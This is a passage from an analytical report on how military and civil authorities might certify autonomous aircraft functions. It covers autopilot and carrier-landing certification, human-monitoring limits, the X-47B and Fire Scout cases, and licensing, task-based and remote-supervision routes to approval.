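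The FAA missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that an executive order of June 2025 had set for the Part 108 rule. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that the FAA had twice reopened the comment period. The most contested provision would change which aircraft has to give way when a drone meets a crewed one at low altitude. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the FAA had submitted the final text on 10 July to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Such reviews can take up to 90 days. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December, after 146 days, with a statutory deadline of 7 December and the argument over right of way unresolved. The final text was not public in July, so it may differ from the proposal.

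Even as a proposal, Part 108 undermines Costello's claim, still repeated from the 2020 literature, that no method existed for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The claim was fair for the Navy but too strong, even then, for aviation as a whole, including civil aviation. In 2019 the European Union adopted a drone regulation (2019/947) that defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Operators can seek authorisation for such flights in the regulation's middle risk category. They do not designate a remote pilot for each flight, but must make sure that each of the pilot's responsibilities and tasks is assigned to somebody. In May 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which chooses an airport and lands there without help if the pilot is incapacitated, on a small Piper aeroplane.

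The civil paths are narrow. Autoland is for an emergency in which the alternative is probably a crash, so an imperfect decision is much easier to accept. The European route depends on an authority's judgement of one operator's plans. Part 108 keeps a human on the loop and limits the size of the aircraft, and it is not yet in force. None of them would cover a ten-tonne military helicopter that routinely picks its own landing zone with troops nearby. The division of responsibility could transfer most easily. A squadron already has a commanding officer who answers for the people they designate to fly, and that officer could answer similarly for a group of aircraft, provided that somebody else has produced the evidence about how those aircraft decide.

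## Telling a pilot relief mode from a system that decides

Naval aircraft already fly long stretches, and even land, without their pilots touching the controls, and the Navy has cleared them to do so. A team with a new automatic function should therefore check whether it needs a new kind of approval at all. A pilot relief mode, which flies part of the flight while the pilot stays responsible, fits the existing process. A system that makes the pilot's decisions does not. Product names are little help in telling them apart, but four questions usually are:

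- Who chose the goal, and how specific is it?
- Did somebody fix the response in advance?
- Who notices if the function fails?
- Who can take over, and will they have time?

The questions about the goal and the response separate automation from autonomy. The command "hold 20,000 feet" gives a machine almost nothing to decide, while "land somewhere safe near the troops" requires it to make most of the decisions a pilot is there to make. The questions about failure and takeover show whether the person designated as pilot still does the pilot's job.

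A team has to ask these questions of each function separately, because the same aircraft can hold its altitude automatically and choose its own landing site. The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Task Force on Autonomy (TFA)*, an industry position paper, also recommends going function by function. However, it treats autonomy as a spectrum and counts automatic functions in modern airliners as autonomous if the pilot on board cannot switch them off. Under the definitions that the 2021 summit adopted, such a function is still automated if engineers fixed its responses beforehand. Being unable to switch it off is a real problem because the pilot can't take over, but an authority deals with that by asking for more reliable equipment and doesn't have to judge whether the machine makes good decisions.

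### From the first autopilot to the F/A-18

The first autopilot, from 1914, kept an aeroplane straight and level. Its gyroscopes sensed a tilt and moved the controls to cancel it. The mechanism had one response to each tilt. The pilot had chosen to fly level, and could see the horizon and push the stick.

The F/A-18 Hornet has far more capable modes, but the answers are the same. Costello traces the modes to the 1970s, when the Navy wanted one person to fly the aircraft and manage its weapons and sensors, and the designers drew on lessons from Vietnam to make it easier to fly. The pilot can tell the aircraft to hold its Mach number, airspeed, altitude, heading or flight path. A pilot using these modes needs to make few control inputs on a trip from St Louis to Phoenix. In combat, the modes free the pilot to concentrate on the mission.

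The most elaborate mode is flight-plan coupling, in which the autopilot follows a stored route. The pilot chose that route, so the autopilot is not navigating in the full sense, though it can look that way. If there is a thunderstorm on the route, the aircraft will fly into it unless the pilot intervenes.

The later Super Hornet is entirely fly-by-wire, meaning that the stick sends signals to a computer, which in Costello's phrase "makes the decision" about which control surfaces to move. The computer decides only in a loose sense. When the pilot asks for a roll, it uses equations that engineers wrote and tested to convert the request into movements of the surfaces. Certifying the software is still hard work, because every update has to go through simulation, laboratory tests with the real hardware and finally flight tests to make sure it hasn't broken something that used to work. But the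 engineers know the correct result of each test because they specified it.

### What the civil autopilot rule expects of the pilot

Civil rules specify in some detail how pilots must be able to monitor and override an autopilot. Under 14 CFR 25.1329, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* rule for airliners, each pilot must have a button on the control wheel that quickly disconnects the autopilot. Pilots must also be able to physically overpower it without creating a hazard. In normal conditions, disconnecting it must disturb the flight path no more than slightly. When it disconnects, both pilots must get a distinct visual and audible warning. The displays must show which mode is active, and the position of the selector switch doesn't count as an indication, presumably because it shows only which mode someone requested.

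The rule also prohibits the autopilot from producing dangerous loads on the aircraft or dangerous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, and requires the system to guard against flying too slowly or too fast. However, its standard for malfunctions assumes that "the pilot begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time".

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the guidance that goes with the rule, gives specific times for what counts as "reasonable". If the autopilot suddenly drives a control surface to its limit, testers should normally allow the pilot at least one second to recognise the failure. In a climb, cruise or descent, they then wait another three seconds before starting the recovery, because a pilot with other things to do won't react at once. On an approach they wait one more second, since the pilot should be watching closely, and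 below about 80 feet they can assume no delay after recognition.

The aircraft therefore has to stay safe through about four seconds of autopilot failure in cruise and two on approach. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a three-degree slope descends about 25 feet in two seconds, even before the fault steepens the descent. Testers use such measurements to set the lowest height at which a crew may leave the autopilot engaged. This method is a good model for the takeover question because it replaces the claim that a pilot is present with a testable number of seconds.

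Slow failures are harder to notice. The FAA accepts that in cruise a gradual roll may go unnoticed for a significant time if the aircraft has no bank-angle alarm. An autopilot can also mask a fault by correcting for it. If one engine loses thrust, the autopilot may bank slightly to stay on course, and if ice builds up on the wings, it may compensate for the change in handling. The aircraft seems to fly normally until the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot suddenly has to control a damaged or iced-up aircraft. When the FAA rewrote the rule in 2006, it knew of no business-jet crashes related to these systems. But Flight International reported that the FAA did point to four incidents, involving autopilot disconnection or pilots using the wrong procedures, that could as easily have been accidents.

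### Landing automatically on a carrier

The most demanding pilot relief mode in naval aviation is probably the one that lands a jet on a moving ship. The Navy began developing it in the late 1950s, mainly to reduce landing accidents. The *Automatic Carrier Landing System (ACLS) Category III Certification Manual* (Schust, Young and Simpson, 1982) describes how the system worked by then.

A radar on the carrier tracks a beacon or reflector on the aircraft. A computer on the ship works out where the aircraft is relative to the touchdown point, removes the effect of the ship's motion and compares the result with a stored path for that type of aircraft. It converts any error into pitch and bank commands and transmits them to the autopilot, while an automatic throttle keeps the wing at the right angle to the air. About 12 seconds before touchdown, the computer starts adding commands that match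 the aircraft's vertical movement to the heaving deck. In the last six to ten seconds, it may add a small pitch correction for the burble, the disturbed air behind the ship. According to *Safety Provisions*, part of a Navy training manual, the computer freezes the commands 1.5 seconds before touchdown and the autopilot holds the aircraft's attitude.

The pilot chooses this automatic landing mode and can take manual control at any point. The pilot could instead hand-fly the last half mile, steer by a cockpit display of deviations from the path, or follow spoken directions from the ship. In every case the goal is a known spot on a known deck. The mode is clearly automation because engineers fixed the path and the rules for correcting errors, even though the computer responds continuously to wind and waves and no two approaches look alike.

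Several people and systems monitor the approach for failures. The pilot can check it against a separate instrument landing system and guiding lights on the deck, and an operator on the ship monitors the radar picture. Another part of the training manual, *Automatic Carrier Landing System*, explains that the autopilot warns the pilot if the automatic mode disconnects or degrades. If the aircraft strays outside preset limits between 12 and 5 seconds from touchdown, the ship's computer orders a wave-off, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. In the last five seconds, when an aircraft at 135 knots covers about 1,100 feet, straying outside the limits no longer triggers that order, so the pilot and the landing signal officer, who watches from the deck, have to catch the error.

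While the automatic mode flies the approach, the pilot's job is to guard the controls. Costello reports that, except in an emergency, the Navy bars pilots from using this mode until they have completed at least one six-month deployment at sea. The restriction applies to the pilots who would seem to need the most help because the Navy relies on the pilot to spot a bad approach, and a new pilot may not know what one looks like. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the pilot, even when the automatic mode is flying.

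The Navy also recertifies the landing system on each aircraft carrier every 24 months and on each amphibious assault ship every 46, whereas it normally certifies an aircraft's hardware and software once and returns to them only when something changes. A new aircraft type, a major overhaul or a relocated antenna can require a full certification, which takes several weeks of work in port, more than a week at sea and 30 to 40 flight hours. Seapower's *Navy Declares IOC for Joint Precision Approach and Landing System* describes the installation and flight certification of the first production unit of a newer system, based on satellite navigation, on USS Carl Vinson in December 2020, after which the Navy declared the system operational.

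### The 15-foot test

A Nimitz-class carrier has four arresting wires about 50 feet apart, and the aircraft's hook should touch down midway between the second and third. The main test for certification is whether the Navy can be 95% confident that the mean touchdown point lies within 15 feet of that spot.

Suppose that testers record $n$ landings with a mean error of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, which measures how widely the landings scatter. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

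$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ is a multiplier from standard tables, a little over 2 for small samples. On the natural reading of the test, the whole interval has to fit within 15 feet of the aim point. In the following invented results, the mean landing is always 6 feet too long.

| Landings | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 20 ft | 6 ± 6.8 ft (−0.8 to 12.8) | Pass |
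| 12 | 20 ft | 6 ± 12.7 ft (−6.7 to 18.7) | Fail |
| 36 | 40 ft | 6 ± 13.5 ft (−7.5 to 19.5) | Fail |
| 80 | 40 ft | 6 ± 8.9 ft (−2.9 to 14.9) | Pass |

The equipment could be identical in the first two rows, but with 12 landings the testers haven't shown that it is accurate enough. The last two rows are closer to historical experience, because Schust and colleagues list average standard deviations of 36 to 45 feet for four aircraft types. In their planning example, testers need 62 landings to estimate the mean to within 10 feet when the standard deviation is 40 feet.

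Fifteen feet is also a tight requirement. On a 3.5-degree glide path, a one-foot error in the assumed height between the tracked beacon and the hook moves the touchdown point about 16 feet along the deck. An accurate computer could fail just because it used the wrong geometry for one type of aircraft.

The test concerns only the mean, so it is a poor guide to the worst landings. The systems in the first and last rows both pass, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, the first will put the hook down beyond the last wire about once in 3,600 landings and the other about once in 24. The 1982 manual therefore also sets standards for the scatter, pilots' ratings and the boarding rate, which is the share of valid automatic attempts that end in a successful automatic touchdown.

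Officials didn't apply even these standards mechanically. The manual reproduces a report from USS Kitty Hawk in which the A-7E attack jet missed the limit for the mean by 35% and exceeded its usual scatter by 36%. Based on these figures, only 60% of automatic landing attempts were expected to succeed. The testers still recommended certification because the deck had been moving and the air was rough, the same aircraft had done well on an earlier visit, and two other types had landed satisfactorily with the same shipboard equipment. They may well have been right, but they relied on expert judgement and used the statistics as one input.

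Costello suggests that a metric like this could be a model for certifying autonomy. It could work for the parts of a task that have a known right answer. When an autonomous helicopter lands in a field it has chosen, testers can measure how far it touches down from its intended spot, just as they do on a carrier. They can't measure the choice of field this way, because there is no known right field to compare it with, and a helicopter that lands within inches of its aim point could still have chosen unsafe ground.

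### How well people watch reliable machines

Both the civil rule and the carrier procedures need somebody to stay alert, and people are not good at watching a machine that nearly always works. Norman Mackworth demonstrated the basic problem in 1948, with radar operators in mind. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

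In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine instruments and occasionally missed a fault. People whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its misses than people whose system alternated between good and poor reliability. When monitoring was their only task, they did well in both cases. The volunteers were not pilots, but a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same complacency among experts, and found that simple practice did not overcome it.

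Costello cites a crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry and its driver died. Neither the car nor the driver braked. The highway safety regulator found no fault in the vehicle, since the driver was supposed to be ready to take over, and Costello treats the crash as a case of too much trust in a machine. The NTSB, however, listed among the causes a design that let the driver disengage for long periods. The NTSB's view is more useful for certification. If a design depends on a person's attention, then whether people actually pay attention is a property of the design, and somebody should test it.

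This complicates the arithmetic of the previous section, where the crash rate was $f \times m$, the rate of failures times the chance that the crew respond wrongly. An engineer using that formula might reduce $f$ and assume $m$ stays the same, but $m$ may rise as failures become rarer. If a better autopilot fails a tenth as often, but its pilots go from mishandling one failure in a hundred to one in twenty, the crash rate only halves. That improvement is still worth having, but the engineer would have expected a tenfold reduction.

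There are good replies, at least for carrier landings. An automatic approach lasts only minutes, and the pilot has little else to do, as was true of the 1993 volunteers when they did well. Pilots were also unlikely to grow complacent about the older system, because they often saw it fall short. The average boarding rates in the 1982 manual ran from 71% to 78%, so more than a fifth of valid attempts ended in some other way, including takeovers by pilots. A newer system that almost never fails would be safer overall, but pilots might monitor it less carefully.

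Engineers can also give part of the monitoring to a machine. Alarms for bank angle or deviation from the path already do this, and automatic ground collision avoidance goes further by recovering the aircraft when the pilot does not react. A machine's attention doesn't lapse, but it detects only the failures it was designed to detect. The case for a human monitor is therefore strongest for unusual failures during short, busy phases of flight. It is weak for an operator who has spent six hours watching several uncrewed aircraft fly without a fault. In that case, "the operator will intervene" should not count as evidence unless somebody has measured how often and how quickly operators notice failures.

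### The X-47B and the Fire Scout

The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet that Northrop Grumman built for the Navy, could detect some of its own failures. On 10 July 2013 it made two arrested landings on USS George H.W. Bush. On the third approach, one of its three navigation computers failed and the aircraft landed instead at NASA's Wallops Island airfield, according to NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*.

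Press accounts disagree about who decided to break off an X-47B carrier landing. In Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013), Navy officials say the drone made the decision itself. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) says a human told it to abort. In *Navy drone fails in third aircraft carrier landing attempt*, Cahn reports Rear Admiral Mat Winter's explanation that the aircraft followed its programming.

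These accounts mostly agree if the wave-off and the diversion are treated as separate events. According to sUAS News' *X-47B aborted third landing attempt* (2013), two of the aircraft's computers detected that the third had failed, and the aircraft pulled up and waited for instructions. The test team then sent it to Wallops. So the aircraft detected the fault and carried out a predetermined wave-off, but people chose where it would land, which was the task reserved for a pilot. A fourth attempt five days later also ended ashore because of what the Navy called a minor problem with test instrumentation. FlightGlobal counted two landings in four attempts.

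Much of the technical detail is proprietary, so Costello interviewed members of the flight test team. Costello writes that the team kept the aircraft simple to get it certified. They hard-coded every emergency procedure, and a human could override the computer whenever the data link was working. If the link failed, the aircraft would fly a planned approach to one of three selected airports, through airspace cleared for it, or ditch in the sea. On that basis, the Navy and the FAA gave it a limited certification for the demonstration.

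The X-47B was therefore neither a pilot relief mode in the ordinary sense nor a system that decides. It had no pilot aboard to relieve, and nobody could take over after a lost link. Officials could read the complete list of things it might do and approve each one, so it could go through a process that had no way of assessing judgement. For the same reason, its success is poor evidence that an aircraft with judgement could do so too.

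Software that picks an airport from a list is a borderline case. If it picks from a few approved options by a simple rule, an official can check every combination, so the response is effectively predetermined. Garmin's Autoland is harder to classify, because engineers wrote the criteria it uses to rank airports, but nobody planned the particular landing it chooses. The more options there are, and the more conditions the software weighs, the less meaningful it is to say that somebody fixed the response in advance. A reasonable place to draw the line is where the experts can no longer review the possible choices and have to assess the method of choosing.

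The MQ-8 Fire Scout is far from being a system that decides, because after a lost link it can only go to a pre-planned landing point. Its operators choose that point and have to make sure beforehand that it will be clear. In August 2010 a Fire Scout from Maryland lost its link and, instead of following its programmed procedure, strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault. The failure was embarrassing but easy to diagnose, because the Navy had written down what the helicopter should have done and could see that it had done something else. If the helicopter had been free to choose its own course, investigators would first have had to decide whether heading for Washington was a malfunction or a bad decision.

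## Choosing a route to approval when no pilot is in charge

If a helicopter chooses its own landing site with nobody supervising, its developer can't present that function to the authorities as a pilot relief mode. The developer has four other ways to seek approval: extend the engineering process that already clears aircraft, ask for something like a pilot's licence for the software, get approval for one automated task at a time, or keep a person responsible from a distance. A real programme would probably combine parts of several, but each requires different evidence and makes different people answerable for an accident.

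### Extending the engineering process

Costello proposes the most complete version of this for the Navy, a method in eight steps:

1. Define the requirements for the behaviour that a pilot would normally provide, and write a specification that captures them.
2. Define the clearance envelope, the set of conditions within which the system may make its own decisions. At the edge of the envelope it has to revert to known, predetermined behaviour.
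3. Analyse the specification to make sure that it meets the requirements.
4. Develop a protocol, or set of control laws, that engineers can trace back to the verified specification.
5. Run a limited set of simulations before any flight, to reduce risk and to check that the system makes its own decisions only inside the envelope.
6. Design the flight tests, because most existing techniques assume that a test pilot is flying the unproven aircraft.
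7. Carry out developmental tests under controlled conditions and operational tests under conditions like those of the real mission.
8. Report the results in full.

These steps are attractive mainly because they produce the kind of evidence that the Navy's technical experts already review. Certification officials, testers and the officers who currently qualify pilots supply the requirements, so the definition of good judgement comes partly from people who already assess it in pilots. With the envelope, the experts approve the limits and what the aircraft does when it reaches them, rather than every choice it might make.

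Costello reports that naval certification officials "concurred" with the method as "a possible avenue", which falls short of adopting it. They thought it worth trying and hoped the lessons would help them develop an approved process before the Navy bought its first autonomous system.

The trial also didn't take any single system through all eight steps in order, so the dissertation can't show that each step's result is good enough for the next step to use. Costello worked through the first four steps on paper for a helicopter landing in an unprepared zone, and based the last three on flight-test data from an existing autonomous helicopter system. The simulation step used a different task, deciding when a valuable but defenceless aircraft should withdraw from an approaching threat.

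The method is weakest at the first step, writing the requirements. Mathematical proof works well when the rule is explicit, and Costello notes that NASA's specialists have concentrated on objective standards, such as keeping 1,000 feet from other aircraft. "Look at the surroundings and choose the best site" is much harder to specify. If the requirements leave something out, every later step can succeed and the helicopter can still crash. Suppose the specification covers slope, wind and obstacles, but nobody thought of loose plastic sheeting, which the downwash can lift into the rotor. A field with sheeting on it is inside the envelope, so the software would follow the specification perfectly and the helicopter would not revert to its predetermined behaviour. Flight tests might reveal the omission, but only if one of the test fields happened to have sheeting on it.

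The 2021 summit also took the engineering route. Participants from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA, the FAA, four manufacturers and three universities agreed on a framework that adapts the existing airworthiness process. According to Costello and Adams, using a hypothetical refuelling task let everyone contribute openly, whereas the government usually discusses such things with one company at a time. The drawback is that nobody had to defend a real design or accept a real risk.

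Costello and Adams follow the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in holding a human ultimately responsible, including for the decision to delegate authority to the system. In practice, the people responsible would probably be the officials who accepted the risk and the commander who sent the aircraft. Costello and Adams also follow the directive in saying that operators should be able to switch functions off if needed, which is hard to reconcile with the summit's assumption that no human would be in or on the loop.

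### Licensing the software as if it were a pilot

The Air Force Research Laboratory paid the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, to study "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems". The resulting report, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), starts from the sound observation that testers of an ordinary system need to know that it will faithfully carry out commands, but an autonomous system must also "dependably command itself".

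Under a licensing approach, a military authority would license an autonomous system for particular missions in particular environments, much as a driver's licence permits someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes. As with a driver's licence, the authority would require adequate evidence but not proof beyond all doubt.

Each licence would depend on a set of "dependability cases". A case consists of a claim, such as "the aircraft will not crash into obstacles", evidence for the claim, and an argument linking the two. The evidence can include mathematical analysis of the design, test results, service history in similar conditions, and the developer's track record.

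Testers also need a way to score decisions. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle, and compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. Testers can use an oracle without knowing the best decision in advance. Even when a good path through rough terrain is hard to choose, they can easily see afterwards that getting stuck was bad. This approach could help them score a helicopter's choice of landing field, which the carrier-landing test can't do. A panel of experienced helicopter commanders could grade the choice, since the proposal allows oracles that rely entirely on expert opinion. The panel would need to look at more than outcomes, though, because a helicopter can land safely after narrowly missing a wire it never detected.

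Developers can build some of these checks into the aircraft, but those checks must be verified too. Tate and colleagues report that developers of the Boeing 787 put a test for misaligned transponder data into the routine that handled such errors. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

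The most practical part of the proposal is that a licence can be widened in stages. An uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that plans its own path might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. The next licences would cover either stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both, and general operations would come last. Records from the restricted flights would help to justify the wider licence. This would be less of a break with current practice than the word "licence" suggests, because the Navy's interim clearances already restrict an aircraft to stated limits and most of the evidence is still engineering evidence.

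A bolder version would also borrow the pilot's examination. Mark Roboff, who chaired a committee on artificial intelligence in aviation at the standards body SAE, discussed this in *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, a 2020 opinion article in Aviation Week. He pointed out that pilots go to ground school and then take a check ride, in which an examiner watches them fly, and that nobody measures their brain activity. He thought regulators could treat neural networks in much the same way, with training data corresponding to ground school, and simulators and tests to the check ride.

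The trouble is that a check ride samples very little. Suppose that an examiner sets $n$ independent, representative situations and the candidate handles all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, the candidate's true error rate is no higher than the $p$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After handling 20 situations without a mistake, the candidate could still have an error rate of 14%. It would need to handle about 30,000 without a mistake to show a rate below one in 10,000, the rate crews need by the earlier calculation for major failures.

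An examiner, like the officers on a Navy oral board, can extrapolate from 20 situations because the candidate is human. Nobody needs to test whether the candidate recognises a child from any angle, knows that a flat surface may be water, or wants to survive. A candidate who copes well with an engine failure and with a lost radio will probably cope with both at once. The examiner has much less basis for extrapolating when a neural network passes the same 20 situations.

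An oral board can also ask candidates to explain their answers. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as it did. They contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it selects speeding as the best way to avoid an accident. A candidate who gives a right answer for a bad reason may get the next one wrong, and a test of performance alone will not reveal the bad reason.

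The analogy with examining a pilot has some merit, because examiners can test software 30,000 times in simulation and apply the result to every identical copy, whereas each human pilot must be examined separately. But these tests are weak evidence unless the simulated situations are as varied as real ones and the simulated sensors fail in the same ways as real sensors. Identical copies also share flaws, so a blind spot in the software is present across the whole fleet at once, rather than endangering one aircraft at a time as a single pilot's would.

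Rivera and Dietrich (2020) write in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* that software won't repeat a mistake once developers have fixed it, but that the fix itself needs recertification, which often takes years and costs millions of dollars. Under a licensing approach, each update would count as a new candidate. Tate and colleagues would require new tests after every change, and would expect to recall a learning system whose decisions had drifted from the standard.

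Neither version is ready to use. Roboff's committee aimed for an accepted way of showing compliance by autumn 2022. A status briefing from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists two published documents, a 2021 statement of concerns and a December 2024 taxonomy, but neither is the standard itself. Tate and colleagues admitted in 2016 that existing methods could not support fielding systems that learn, and that even the safety literature offered few concrete ways to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system. In a later note, the Institute for Defense Analyses observed that defence safety bodies already act as certifiers but do not fit their work well into development and testing, and a licensing authority would need all that evidence in one place.

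A human pilot's licence also identifies a person who can lose it. An authority can protect the public by grounding software, but the threat of grounding won't change how the software flies. Responsibility would have to pass to the authority that licensed the software or the unit that used the aircraft.

### Approving one task at a time

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the idea that designers automate tasks rather than whole aircraft. On this view, the term "autonomous aircraft" is too broad for writing requirements. Even a task like navigation may need to be broken down further before an authority can decide what to require of the automation and the pilot.

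The framework has four categories. The landing-site examples in this table are illustrations, not the FAA's own.

| Category | What the automation does | Choosing a landing site |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps a pilot who performs the task | Marks slopes and obstacles on a display, and the pilot chooses |
| Supervised | Performs the task while a pilot monitors it and can take over | Chooses and approaches a site while the pilot guards the controls |
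| Alternative | Performs the task unsupervised, though perhaps not in all conditions | Chooses unaided by day over open country, and leaves towns and night landings to the pilot |
| Autonomous | Performs the task unsupervised, and the pilot has no means of doing it | Chooses every site in every condition the aircraft may meet |

"Autonomous" has a different meaning here from the one the 2021 summit adopted. A system counts as autonomous if the pilot cannot perform its task. A fuel control that follows fixed rules but has no manual backup would therefore count, while a system that used its own judgement to pick landing sites would not if the pilot could still pick one.

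Approving tasks separately suits a cautious authority. The FAA wants to work within existing rules where possible and to require stronger evidence for riskier operations. Rivera and Dietrich describe a similar approach from the standards body ASTM, in which imperfect automation could qualify if it made flying safer than the available human alternative. That comparison requires a figure for human performance, but pilots vary widely. Software might be safer than the weakest qualified pilot but less safe than the average one, so whoever chooses the benchmark may effectively decide whether the software is approved.

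But a pilot also has to handle problems that are not on the list of tasks. The FAA acknowledges that aircraft sometimes meet conditions that the designer and operator did not plan for, that the pilot then has to manage with whatever is available, and that this becomes difficult or impossible once the relevant tasks are autonomous. A developer could get each task approved separately and still have nobody to deal with a problem that falls outside all of them.

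Tasks can also interfere with each other. A route planner that avoids a storm may use up the fuel that a separately approved landing function needs to reach a second site. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of the automated tasks can itself become a significant risk.

The last step, from alternative to autonomous, is much larger than the others. The FAA requires an autonomous function to behave appropriately in "all possible operational conditions", because nobody can step in. A good record as alternative automation doesn't demonstrate this, because a pilot took over in the conditions the automation couldn't handle, so the record doesn't show how it would perform in the hardest cases.

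Responsibility is clear as long as there is a pilot. The manufacturer is responsible for designing a system that performs its intended function, the pilot for flying safely, and the operating company for supporting the pilot. Somebody must also take responsibility for the whole system, including ground stations and outside services. If no pilot remains, the framework does not reassign the pilot's responsibility.

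The FAA also tells designers to avoid language that makes automation sound human, including "teaming" and "assistant", because it can give people the wrong idea of what a system can do. "Automation is a tool, not a person," it says. A pilot's licence for software is hard to reconcile with that advice. Software can still be judged by its performance, since engineers judge tools that way too. But the advice is a good reason not to assume that software that passes a pilot's test has a pilot's other abilities.

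### Keeping a person responsible at a distance

Keeping a human supervisor is legally the easiest route, because the rules already call for a responsible person and the developer can supply one. Xwing was developing an uncrewed cargo aircraft from an existing Cessna. In an announcement carried by Inside Unmanned Systems, *Xwing's Superpilot Becomes FAA's First 'Standard' UAS Certification Project*, the company described its technology as fully autonomous from gate to gate but said that a human on the loop would supervise. The FAA's acceptance of the project started the certification process and was not an approval.

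Whether the distant person makes the flight safer depends largely on time. The operator can prevent an accident only if

$$t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{available}},$$

where the terms on the left are the delay in the data link, the time the operator takes to notice and to decide, and the time the aircraft takes to respond. On the right is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment at which a command would help.

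An operator watching several screens is unlikely to react faster than the four seconds that the FAA allows an airliner pilot in cruise. The data link adds another second, so the command arrives after five seconds. A helicopter approaching at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in that time, so the operator could not prevent a collision with a lorry that drove onto the landing site when the helicopter was 80 metres away.

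Supervising several aircraft makes this worse. If an operator has ten aircraft and each needs two minutes of attention an hour, the operator is busy with one of them for a third of the time, and an emergency on another may have to wait. In war, the enemy may also jam the data link, cutting the operator off from the aircraft when the mission is most dangerous.

Rivera and Dietrich argue that people make poor backups and that handing control back to them defeats the purpose of autonomy. They would rather have an aircraft that can detect when its systems have degraded and switch to a simpler, safer mode. For example, if it can no longer assess an unprepared landing site with its cameras, it could use navigation aids to reach a known helipad.

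A remote operator is much more useful for slower decisions. An operator with twenty minutes' warning of a storm can redirect the aircraft, and one who sees a forecast of fog can cancel the launch. An application that uses this route should therefore list the operator's decisions, give measured times for them, and show that the aircraft can handle anything that needs a faster response on its own.

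### How the routes compare

| Route | Evidence needed | Treatment of unforeseen events | Who answers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend engineering certification | Verified requirements, traceable control laws, simulation and flight tests | The aircraft reverts to fixed behaviour at the edge of its envelope, but hazards missing from the requirements remain | Officials who accepted the risk and the commander who sent the aircraft |
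| License the software | Dependability cases, scored performance and service history | Good performance in the sample has to carry over to new situations | The licensing authority and the unit using the aircraft |
| Approve task by task | Evidence for each task and for the tasks in combination | The pilot deals with them, for as long as there is one | Manufacturer for the design, pilot for the flight, operating company for support |
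| Keep a distant human responsible | Measured reaction times, workload and reliability of the data link | The operator deals with slow problems, and the aircraft needs its own protection against fast ones | The named operator, though fairly only if intervention was possible |

The entries on accountability for the engineering and licensing routes are partly inferred. Costello asks who would be responsible if something unexpected happened, and Tate and colleagues do not name anyone as responsible.

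### What military authorities have chosen

Britain has published the clearest choice. The Military Aviation Authority's notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) takes the engineering route, though it borrows from the others. It treats artificial intelligence as conceptually the same as any other way of developing a system, and the developer must assure the result to the required level with enough evidence of the right type.

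Where software replaces human decisions, the Military Aviation Authority wants applicants to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the applicant may be able to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". On an ordinary reading, this would let software do worse than people in some situations if it made up for it in others. It also requires knowing how well people perform the task, the same benchmark problem that Rivera and Dietrich raise.

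The Military Aviation Authority says testing is not sufficient, because tests cannot cover all foreseeable operating conditions and cannot replace proper assurance during development. This is a strong argument against using a check ride as the main evidence. For early uses of machine learning, the Authority recommends models that stay fixed after training, a defined range of operating conditions, and conventional safety monitors. The guidance it lists as useful includes the standard that Roboff's old committee was still developing.

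For uncrewed aircraft outside the certified category, the notice suggests that manual overrides and "kill" switches could make up for weak assurance of systems that adapt in flight. Both rely on a distant human, who faces the same limits on time. A kill switch is also less useful in an aircraft than in a car, because an aircraft can't simply stop and has to come down somewhere.

The US Air Force made a similar choice earlier. Its *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises programme offices on how to tailor the existing certification criteria, mainly the section of MIL-HDBK-516C on computer systems and software. The Department of the Air Force (2025) revised its airworthiness policy directive in April, but the changes it lists concern format, clearer guidance and the creation of the Space Force, so the 2022 advisory is a better guide to how the service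 would handle an autonomous function.

The National Airworthiness Council's working group on artificial intelligence endorsed the results of the 2021 summit and held another in 2022. *The National Airworthiness Council artificial intelligence working group (NACAIWG) summit proceedings 2022* (Parry, Costello and colleagues, 2023) covers the later summit in six pages. The group can help the services agree, but only an airworthiness authority can issue a clearance. NATO's standard for large drones, which still excludes non-deterministic flight, leaves the choice of route to national authorities.

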